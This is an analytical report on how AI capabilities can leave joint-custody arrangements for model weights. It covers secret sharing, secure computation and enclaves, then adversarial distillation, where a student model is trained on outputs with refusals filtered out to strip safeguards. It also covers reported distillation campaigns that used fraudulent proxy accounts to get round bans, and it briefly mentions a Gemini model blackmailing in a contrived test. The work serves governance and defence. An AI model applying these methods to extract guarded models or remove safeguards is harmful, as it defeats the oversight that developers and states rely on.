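# How AI capabilities can leave joint custody without the keys being broken: distillation, model extraction, retained copies and unilateral release

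## What joint custody of model weights protects and what it leaves open

Joint custody of an AI model is an arrangement in which several parties, usually states, each hold a piece of what anyone would need to run the model, so that no single party can run it or give it away. They guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model together with its architecture (the fixed plan for combining them). In training, a computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and repeatedly adjusts each weight to shrink the error. For a leading model, this takes a very large data centre and a great deal of money, but the resulting weights are just a file. In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. Its eight billion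 weights took up about 16 gigabytes of memory, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Leading models are much larger, but copying their files still costs next to nothing compared with training them.

Running a trained model is called inference. The processors multiply the numbers that represent the user's text by the weights, layer after layer, and produce a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They pick a token, append it to the text and repeat the process. In ordinary inference, the weights must be in the processors' memory in readable form. Most users have no access to the weights. They send a prompt to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface) and get an answer back. Someone who has the weights file can do far more, such as run the model without limits or logs, retrain it for another purpose, or give it to others.

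The case for joint custody starts with parties who distrust each other but would still rather cooperate than race. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) imagines two institutes, Alpha and Beta, each worried about the risks the other might take with a new system. Alpha might accept some control by Beta over its own system in exchange for the same control over Beta's. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) calls the general idea shared model governance, and adds that parties who pool money to train one model will each want a say in what happens to it. Critch and Krueger also warn that keyholders who disagree about whether the system is working properly might stop it so often that it is useless, and that a party able to switch off something a society depends on could threaten to do so.

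Earlier plans for an international project relied on securing a physical site. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, cut off from the internet, staffed by vetted scientists and located on neutral ground. A project hosted by the United States would not be on neutral ground. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, tries to solve this problem in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), which defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

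The note proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Companies would build the models under contract. Half the data centres would be in the United States, with kill switches accessible to the leaders of every founding state. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The stated purpose is to guard against American defection, for example the US seizing the data centres once AGI exists. Releasing the weights would count as a major decision, with a stricter approval requirement than ordinary business.

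The note is, by its own description, a work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics, and it contains no engineering design for the lock. It is still concrete enough to reason about, and one important clause does not involve keys. Outside states that agree to stop training frontier models would be "in good standing" and would get cheap, restricted API access. The project would therefore send the model's outputs to governments that hold no share of the key, as part of the bargain that keeps them from building rival models.

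### Splitting a key

The standard tool for a six-of-nine lock is secret sharing, in the form that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A smaller case shows how it works. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. A dealer picks a random number, say 3, and forms the line

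f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. The keyholders receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 (the remainder when 13 is divided by 11) and 5 (the remainder when 16 is divided by 11).

Two points determine a line, so the keyholders with 10 and 2 can recover the secret together. They subtract to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, then step back from x = 1 to x = 0 and get 10 − 3 = 7. The keyholder with 10 cannot narrow down the secret alone. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 10, a secret of 4 would require a slope of 6, and each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven remain equally likely. More computing power does not help, because the share alone holds no information about the secret.

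To require six of nine shares, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree five instead of a line and hands out nine points on it. Any six points determine the curve, but five leave every possible secret as likely as before. Each share is as large as the secret, so if the weights themselves were split, each founder would have to store a file the size of the whole model. The sensible design is to encrypt the weights once with an ordinary cipher and split only the key into shares, since the key is just a few hundred bits long. Forethought's wording could mean either design.

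Cryptographers call the list of groups able to recover a secret its access structure. In the nine-member example it contains 130 groups, made up of the 84 possible sets of six and every larger set. Any four founders can block an unlocking by refusing. Each founder counts equally, although the US would hold 52 per cent of the project's equity, and 28 of the 84 sets of six leave the US out. This is a strong check on the dominant member on paper, but whether it works in practice depends on what happens after six founders agree to an unlocking.

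### Computing without unlocking

Ordinary inference needs unencrypted weights, so the jointly held key must be used to decrypt them before the model can run. Four techniques aim to avoid this decryption or limit its consequences.

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs. Reuel and colleagues describe the version that suits joint custody, in which every weight is split into shares and the shareholders run the model on the shares. The keyholders can add shared numbers without exchanging messages. Suppose the three keyholders also share the number 2 along the line 2 + 5x, which gives them 7, 1 and 6. If each adds its two shares, they get 6, 3 and 0, which are valid shares of 9, the sum of the two secrets. Multiplication is harder because the products of each keyholder's two shares, 4, 2 and 8, lie on a quadratic curve, so two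 keyholders can no longer recover the result. The parties have to exchange messages to get back to a line, and a language model performs billions of multiplications.

The textbook multiplication method works for a quorum of five of nine founders but not for six of nine. With six, multiplying two curves of degree five gives a curve of degree ten, which takes eleven points to determine, and the nine founders have only nine points between them. They would need heavier protocols that prepare extra secret material in advance.

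Distance between the parties also slows inference. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests of secret-shared inference with 11 to 63 parties, so nine is a workable number. Its simulated long-distance network had a round trip of 40 milliseconds, but a real one between the Netherlands and New Zealand takes several times longer. If the round trip takes 280 milliseconds and a model of 32 layers needs only ten exchanges per layer, the parties would wait about 90 seconds for every token. Putting all nine servers in one building would shorten the wait, but whoever owns the building would then have physical possession of all the shares.

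Systems with two servers are further along, but on models far smaller than frontier models. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes one that runs BERT-large, a 2018 language model with a few hundred million weights. It cuts latency, traffic, key-generation time and key size by 16 to 26 per cent compared with the previous best system of its kind. Each inference still uses up its own batch of key material.

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them and produce an encrypted answer. For joint custody, its appeal is that the answers could be encrypted under a key the founders hold jointly, so a quorum would have to help decrypt each one. Reuel and colleagues put the slowdown for this and for multiparty computation at about a hundredfold, based on work from 2019 to 2023. For language models, that now looks optimistic. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation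 for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, to pass a 128-token prompt through the model once, which yields at most the first token of an answer. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for a similar pass on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one H100 does this in a small fraction of a second, so the slowdown is still in the thousands.

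These systems achieve an impressive speed-up while hiding the user's prompt from the server. Fan and colleagues state that the server holds the weights unencrypted and that their design does not protect them. Joint custody needs the weights encrypted too, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. The published figures are therefore probably a lower bound for joint custody.

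A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that holds data and runs code the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also issue a signed statement of which program it is running, known as attestation. The founders could agree on a program, check the statement, and release the key only to a chip that runs that program and nothing else. This option slows the model far less than the others. *SecureInfer* (2025) describes a hybrid that keeps sensitive parts of a language model inside such an area, also called an enclave, and passes other work to an ordinary graphics processor. The hybrid ran at 8.44 tokens a second, 2.06 times slower than the graphics processor alone. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which measured several types of protected processor, calls them the only pragmatic protection for language-model inference at present.

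This arrangement requires the founders to trust the hardware. The chip sits in the host's building, where the host has unlimited time to try to tamper with it, and Reuel and colleagues find limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. They also describe the use of trusted execution environments for shared governance as still hypothetical. Attestation is only as reliable as the manufacturer's signing keys, and the leading designers of AI chips are American companies, so a system meant to restrain the US would depend partly on firms under US jurisdiction.

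Model splitting gives each party some of the model's layers and uses no cryptography. Shrestha and colleagues tried a version over the internet in which the model's owner keeps the first and last layers and outside servers run the rest. For 50-token answers, Llama 3.1 8B produced 38 tokens a second on one machine, about 4.3 with one outside stage, and 1.15 with the middle layers divided between two. Longer answers were slower still. Every stage has to help compute every token, so one party's refusal stops the model unless someone else has a copy of that party's layers. Unlike a Shamir share, each piece of a split model is a readable part of the real weights, so the protection depends on how hard the missing layers are to rebuild.

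### Stored, running, answering

The strong cryptographic methods are too slow for large models, so the realistic way to build the nine-member lock today is to encrypt the weights file, split the key among the members, and have six founders combine their shares when the project wants to use the model. How much this protects the weights depends on whether they are stored or in use.

Joint custody protects the model weights while they are stored in encrypted form. A founder who steals the encrypted file cannot read it, and neither can five founders acting together. Nobody can use the weights alone except someone who still has a copy from before the encryption. This exception matters because training requires readable weights, and in the Forethought plan a contractor does the training and so handles them in that form.

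Once six founders agree and the host loads the model, the readable weights are in the host's memory. The host can then copy them, retrain them or run extra copies without asking anybody, because the threshold applies only to opening the file. In practice, the access structure gains a new group whose only member is the host. In the nine-member example, the host will often be the United States, the party the lock is meant to restrain. The lock protects the weights best while the model is switched off, but a useful model runs all day, every day. Protection is therefore weakest at the moment Forethought worries about, when AGI exists and is at work in American data centres.

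The kill switches help a little, since they can halt a data centre, but they can't stop a copy that someone has already moved elsewhere. A trusted execution environment helps more, if it stays secure, because the agreed program could require fresh approval from six founders every day and block export of the weights. Only multiparty computation or jointly keyed homomorphic encryption would make every answer depend on the quorum's consent, and neither is yet practical at scale.

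Even if these protections worked perfectly, they would not cover the model's answers, which customers must receive in readable form. Customers need an account but no share of the key. In the nine-member example, the account holders would include governments outside the founding group, and each could store whatever it received. The project can cap their queries, log them and refuse some of them, which is presumably what "restricted" access means, but it cannot control what they do with the answers.

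### What no lock can hide

Better cryptography will not prevent leaks through a model's outputs. Multiparty computation is secure if the parties could have produced everything they see during the protocol from their own inputs and the final output. This definition does not limit what the output itself reveals, so a protocol can meet it fully even when the output gives away the secret.

The line from the key-sharing example can also serve as a simple model with secret weights 7 and 3. The service answers a query x with 7 + 3x modulo 11. Even if nine founders compute each answer under flawless encryption, a customer who knows that the model is a line can recover both weights with two queries. The query x = 0 returns 7, which is the first weight, and x = 1 returns 10, so the second weight is 10 − 7 = 3.

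Boaz Barak and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, studied whether a program can be obfuscated, meaning that its code is scrambled so that it still works but reveals no more than queries to it would. Under that standard, obfuscation cannot protect a function that someone can learn from queries. They proved that for some functions that nobody can feasibly learn from queries, any working code, however scrambled, reveals a secret that queries would not. Their proof uses a program that returns a hidden value at one hidden input and zero everywhere else. Someone who can only query the program will almost never find that input, but someone who holds its code can feed that code to a companion program built to recognise it. Giving the host a scrambled copy of a model is therefore not a general substitute for withholding the weights.

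Keeping the code secret is no defence if queries are enough to learn the function, but this limit does not specify how many queries that takes, so it does not show that customers can copy every model behind an API in practice. Two queries are enough for a line because it has two unknowns and the customer knows it is a line. A frontier model has a vast number of weights, its architecture is usually secret, and its answers are samples of text instead of exact values. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens. And if modern cryptography is sound, not all neural networks are easy to learn, because a large enough network can compute a cipher, and nobody without the key can predict a cipher's next output from the earlier ones.

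However, nobody has proved that frontier models are hard to learn from their answers, and someone who wants the capability may not need to reproduce the exact function. A different model that is nearly as good at writing software or designing proteins would be enough. They also start with a trained model of their own and a good deal of public knowledge. The number of answers needed, their cost and the quality of the copy have to be measured.

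Even when the key scheme works, a model's capabilities can leave joint custody in several ways. A customer can train its own model on the answers it receives (distillation). Someone may recover actual weights from the answers or, where the scheme split the model instead of a key, try to rebuild the whole model from one party's part. A researcher, tester, host or government that lawfully received readable weights for a stated purpose can keep this authorised copy after the purpose has ended. Anyone with a readable copy can publish it online, however the founders would have voted.

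## Distillation: training another model on the outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. It is the easiest of these routes to start on, because it takes only a customer's account or answers that other customers have saved. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes it as a cheap way to move capabilities from large models to small ones with minimal loss of performance, though the loss is often large in the experiments below.

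Distillation is standard practice. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models, and that the research institute Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones. Companies also distil their own large models into cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a problem for joint custody when a customer distils a model without the consent of the parties that control it, which the industry calls adversarial distillation.

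### From prompts to a trained student

The developer first picks the prompts, which largely determine what the student can learn. A developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built a narrow and a broad dataset for imitating ChatGPT. The narrow set used short factual questions that Wikipedia can answer. They started with ten examples, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000 more. For the broad set, they gathered conversations that users had posted publicly. One website supplied about 90,000 dialogues, 50,000 of which remained after they removed duplicates and non-English conversations. A published research collection and two chat servers supplied tens of thousands more. Collecting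 the broad set cost nothing and did not require using OpenAI's service, so a cap on each customer's queries would not have prevented it.

Next, the developer collects the answers and anything else the service shows, such as a summary of the model's reasoning or a record of the tools it used. The most valuable extra is the reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its final answer, because it contains steps the answer leaves out.

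The developer then filters the collection, first removing duplicates, refusals and garbled answers. A program can compare the final results of mathematics problems with known solutions and run code against tests, so the developer can discard many of the teacher's mistakes without reading them. The developer can also give some examples more weight than others. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) models a student that gives more weight to high-value examples, which suggests that the number of answers taken is a poor guide to how much the student gained.

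The developer then fine-tunes a base model, one that has already been through general training, by adjusting its weights to make the teacher's text more probable. This needs far less hardware than the original training. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) fine-tuned student models with seven and eight billion weights on eight Nvidia A100s, data-centre chips first sold in 2020.

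Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning. The student attempts problems many times, a program checks the results, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. This stage can run without the teacher, so the teacher's owners have no queries to observe.

### What the student is trained to match

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the student's output is from the target. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the standard version for a developer who can see all of the teacher's probabilities. A language model first gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, then turns the scores into probabilities:

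pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, and a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher's scores are 6 for Canberra, 3 for Sydney and 0 for Paris. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 95, 5 and 0.2 per cent. At T = 3 they are 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the student can now learn much more easily that Sydney is a more sensible mistake than Paris. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss is

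L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ(T) log qᵢ(T)

and it is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The factor T² is there because a higher temperature shrinks the corrections that training makes to the weights. Where the right answer is known, developers can add the ordinary loss on that answer.

Hinton and his co-authors tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to guess 3 too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

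A customer who receives only text has to use a simpler loss. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The lower the probability the student gave to the token the teacher produced, the higher the loss at that position. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and 95 per cent gives 0.05. Zhang and colleagues use this loss with y as the reasoning trace followed by the answer, so the student is trained to reproduce both.

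The text version gives the customer less information per answer, because a single answer of "Canberra" doesn't show how likely Sydney was. But if the service samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, about one answer in twenty will be Sydney and about one in 400 will be Paris. Averaged over many such answers, the text loss equals the full-probability loss at T = 1. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes distillation noisier and requires more queries, but it doesn't change the training target.

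### The teacher as marker and tutor

A student model can also learn from a teacher's judgments of its answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, includes judgments about which answers are better, and why, among the material that can train another model.

The direct way to use such judgments is to have the teacher score the student's answers during reinforcement learning. Suppose the student writes four answers to one question and the teacher gives them 9, 5, 4 and 2 out of ten, an average of 5. In one common method, training makes the first answer more probable, makes the last two less probable, and leaves the answer that scored 5 alone.

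The alternative is to ask the teacher to compare pairs of answers, then train a separate reward model, r, to predict its preferences. The usual loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the reward model scores the answer the teacher preferred two points higher than the other, it predicts the teacher's choice with 88 per cent confidence and the loss is 0.13, compared with 2.13 if it scores that answer two points lower. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of attempts on the developer's own machines without another query to the teacher. It will have errors, and a student that trains against it for long enough tends to exploit them. Because the teacher's verdict can be a single word, it is hard to limit grading by counting the text that leaves the service.

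In on-policy distillation, the teacher evaluates text the student wrote. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the student only how the teacher continues the teacher's own text, so once the student diverges from the teacher, it has to continue from text that appeared in none of the teacher's answers. Divergence is nearly unavoidable in long answers. A student that diverges at 1 per cent of tokens will do so at least once in 99 per cent of 500-token answers.

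To deal with this, the student writes the answer, and the teacher then computes how probable it would have found each of the student's tokens. Averaged over many attempts, the loss is

L = Σₜ [log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

where the tokens y are now the student's. If the student chose a token with a probability of 60 per cent and the teacher would have given it 1 per cent, that token adds 4.1 to the loss. If both would have given it 60 per cent, it adds nothing. The student thus gets a correction at every step, whereas a check of the final result gives it one mark for the whole answer.

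This method needs the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write, and a text-only service does not supply them. A customer can still submit the student's attempt, ask for the first mistake and a corrected continuation, and fine-tune on the reply, but this is slower and loses much of the detail. The founders in the nine-member example could therefore make distillation harder by having the API return only text.

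### How much capability transfers

The best-known sceptical result comes from the early days of ChatGPT, when Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned base models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The copies looked very good at first. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's in blind comparisons on 255 prompts.

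On Natural Questions, however, a benchmark of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-weight base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad set of conversations lowered the student's score to 15. Training on the narrow set of factual questions raised it to 27, closing seven points of the eleven-point gap. The broadly trained students had instead picked up ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13 per cent of the time and the most heavily trained student 81 per cent. The students also sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT when they were wrong.

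Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model helps far more than additional imitation data, and that matching the target model broadly would take an imitation dataset closer in size to the general training data. They listed methods they had not tried, including reinforcement learning with the target model's help and better selection of examples, both of which developers have since adopted.

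In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with its reasoning traces visible, along with six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. The same base model scored 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it with long reinforcement learning and no teacher.

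Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) needed much less data in *s1*. They selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and collected reasoning traces for them from a Google model. Fine-tuning on these raised a 32-billion-weight model's score on the AIME 2024 exam from 26.7 to 50 per cent. Fine-tuning on a random 1,000 from the same pool raised it only to 36.7 per cent. The exam has just 30 questions, so the full gain is seven more correct answers, which is still a lot for so small a training set.

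These results conflict with the 2023 paper less than they seem to. The later student models started from much stronger base models, were trained on worked solutions instead of final answers, and were tested on the same subject they were trained on. Narrow imitation also worked in 2023. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the most likely explanation for s1 is that its base model already had most of the knowledge and the traces taught it to use that knowledge at length. Gudibande and colleagues similarly saw fine-tuning as a way to bring out knowledge a model already has.

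That makes the base model the main limit on what a customer can take. Zhang and colleagues compared R1 with its smallest official student, which has 1.5 billion weights. The student came fairly close on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, scoring 81.4 per cent to R1's 91.6. It fell far behind on JEEBench, which draws on India's engineering entrance exam, with 32.6 per cent to R1's 87.1, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 27.6 to 74.9. A customer who wants to copy a frontier model's hardest skills probably needs a base model not far behind the frontier.

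Zhang and colleagues also trained two students, Qwen with seven billion weights and Llama with eight billion, on R1's answers to 10,000 questions. With R1's real traces included, Qwen rose from 28.3 to 43.7 per cent on JEEBench, closing about a quarter of the gap to R1. With final answers alone, it fell to 21.6. Llama rose from 42.1 to 59.6 per cent on MATH500 with traces and only to 44 without them. But Llama got worse at programming even with the real traces, dropping from 13.1 to 9.8 per cent. The questions covered programming as well as mathematics and science, so including a subject in the prompts does not guarantee a gain in it.

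Some of a student model's improvement after distillation may not come from the teacher. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American open-weight models for financial reasoning, using a stronger Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, as the teacher. The students improved, but a model trained on its own outputs reached the same score. The researchers' company, CTGT, sells specialised models, and finance may be an unusually easy case. Still, a before-and-after score can overstate what a customer took from the teacher, and few experiments include a self-trained model for comparison.

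### Learning from what users can see

Providers now commonly hide the reasoning trace and show a summary. The experiments with R1 suggest this should make distillation much less effective, and in November 2026 OpenAI published an internal study of how much difference it makes. The teacher was a model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 flagship, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI trained two copies of the same pretrained student, one on what users normally see (final answers, reasoning summaries and the record of tool use) and the other on the teacher's exact traces. It then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

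日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the study, gives the scores on two cybersecurity tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known weaknesses in software such as browsers. The scores in the table are percentages. Both student models could use up to about 520,000 tokens per attempt, the largest budget in the study.

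| Test and stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, after fine-tuning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after fine-tuning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The exact traces helped in all four comparisons. OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities, and that a large enough collection can teach skills beyond the tasks the teacher was given. The second conclusion matters for any scheme that screens requests, because the teacher's tasks were legitimate but the tests measured skills an attacker could use.

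The same results show that withholding the exact traces gives little protection once the student trains further. After fine-tuning, the summary student's score on SEC-bench Pro was about a ninth of the exact-trace student's. After reinforcement learning, it was four fifths. On both tests, the summary student with reinforcement learning beat the exact-trace student without it. Someone who can't get the traces can apparently make up much of the loss with more computing power.

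At smaller budgets, the result reversed. With about 16,000 tokens per attempt after reinforcement learning, the summary student scored 18 per cent on ExploitBench and the exact-trace student 13.6, as 日本時事新聞 also reports. Sources differ slightly on where the exact-trace student regains its advantage. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* refers to higher budgets in general, but OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that it led only at the largest one. If the latter is right, the case for hiding traces from a determined distiller depends on a single setting, though an important one, since serious attackers can run long attempts.

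This is one company's study of its own product, with one student model and one training recipe, and OpenAI is still testing others. Both students learned from the teacher, so the gap between them measures only the value of the hidden traces. Measuring the value of distillation as a whole would require a third student trained with the same reinforcement learning but no teacher.

Academic work is less encouraging about hiding reasoning traces as a defense. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, students trained on data easily obtained from current APIs improved at reasoning as much as students trained on full hidden traces. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that hiding the traces does not fully prevent reasoning ability from transferring. The disagreement with OpenAI is about how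 much the hidden traces add, and it may be due to differences in tasks, length of reinforcement learning and test-time compute. None of the three sources suggests that a student learns nothing useful from visible outputs.

### What 16 million answers cost

A rough price shows who could afford this. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, recounts Anthropic's disclosure in February 2026 that some 24,000 fraudulent accounts had made 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. Assume that each answer ran to 2,000 tokens and that the service charged $25 per million output tokens. Then

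16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens, and 32,000 × $25 = $800,000.

This is a small sum for a state or a large company, and it would buy more than 200 times as much text as Gudibande and colleagues used in their largest experiment. They thought a broad copy would need an enormous collection of text, so the data for one is much easier to obtain now than it was in 2023.

The price per answer could easily be several times lower or higher. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap commercial model, at $173. At that rate, 16 million queries would cost about $277,000. But customers often pay for hidden reasoning tokens as well. R1's traces in the same experiments averaged about 6,100 tokens, and if the teacher generated that many before every answer, the $800,000 estimate would rise to roughly $3.25 million. Prompts also cost extra, and in programming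 work they can be far longer than the replies.

Fine-tuning would add little to the cost. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one pass through 32 billion tokens with a student model of 100 billion weights takes about 2 × 10²² operations. An Nvidia H100 chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need some 13,000 hours, which would cost about $40,000 at $3 an hour.

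The estimate leaves out the base model. A developer without a strong one must train it at great expense or download one that somebody else has published. Reinforcement learning also requires computing power, often much more than the fine-tuning, and problems whose answers a program can check. The developer must also pay for engineers, failed runs, and replacements for accounts that the provider closes. The Frontier Model Forum lists computing power and the number of outputs obtained among the factors that determine how capable the student becomes.

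In the nine-member example, outside states with API access promise not to train frontier models. If inspectors checked compliance by measuring computing power, the fine-tuning run above would be hard to notice, because it takes about one five-hundredth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The agreement would have to cover the data a state trains on as well as the computing power it uses, and training data is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

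### Skills without the safeguards

A provider can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which puts that safeguard in the model's weights. It can also add safeguards outside the deployed model by running classifiers (smaller models that screen inputs and outputs), checking who its customers are and keeping logs. Trained refusal is the only one of these safeguards that a student model can learn from the text, and only if the text includes examples of refusals.

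Student models sometimes inherit the teacher's restraint. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students produced less toxic text as they learned from more of ChatGPT's output, because they copied its habit of declining certain requests. But their broad training set consisted of ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT, including its refusals. Someone who wants the skills without the restraint can filter out the refusals or, as in OpenAI's study, collect only harmless programming work, which the teacher would have little reason to refuse.

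The evidence on other traits is mixed. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher in the finance experiment, censors itself heavily on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Yu and colleagues tested its students with 76 pairs of questions and found none more censored than the untouched American base model. But in research at Google DeepMind, Engels and Nanda (2026, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*) traced two faults in a version of Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that had written its fine-tuning examples. For certain small sets of prompts, dropping the examples did not remove the faults, but replacing the answers with another model's did. A teacher's caution might therefore survive some filtering, but nobody can yet predict which traits will carry over, and the student's owner can always train it further to remove what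 is left.

Distillation cannot carry over the protections around the model, such as the founders' vote and the kill switches in the nine-member example. A government that distils the project's model gets a student model that it can run on its own machines, for any purpose, without asking any founder. OpenAI gives the example of a distilled model that helps with cyberattacks that the original would have refused to assist or that its safeguards would have blocked.

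Such a student would probably be weaker than the project's model outside the subjects the student's owner had paid for, and perhaps within them too. It would be a different model, with its own weights and quite possibly its own architecture, so the founders could check the encrypted file and all nine key shares and find nothing wrong.

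## Large-scale distillation of deployed models and the defences against it

American AI companies and the US government accuse several Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a large scale since late 2024. The laboratories allegedly did this without the weights, using customer accounts, many of them fraudulent, and transcripts bought from third parties. Their campaigns are the closest real case to an outside state in the nine-member example that wants more from its API access than the founders meant to give. Most of the evidence comes from the targeted companies.

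### What the companies and agencies reported

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the 16 million exchanges the company disclosed in February to three Chinese laboratories: MiniMax (more than 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). The laboratories used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access to them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

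MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted Claude's ability to program and use software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic is highly confident that it has identified the laboratory behind each campaign. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic also used it to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic published its counts and reasoning but not the underlying records, so nobody outside the company can check the attribution.

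The traffic then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, names seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the last column gives the daily average for each.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
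| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's exchanges come to about 300 billion tokens and $7.5 million, under the same assumptions as for the February campaign above (2,000 tokens per answer and $25 per million tokens). Anthropic says these exchanges helped train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The totals overstate the number of new training examples, since Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

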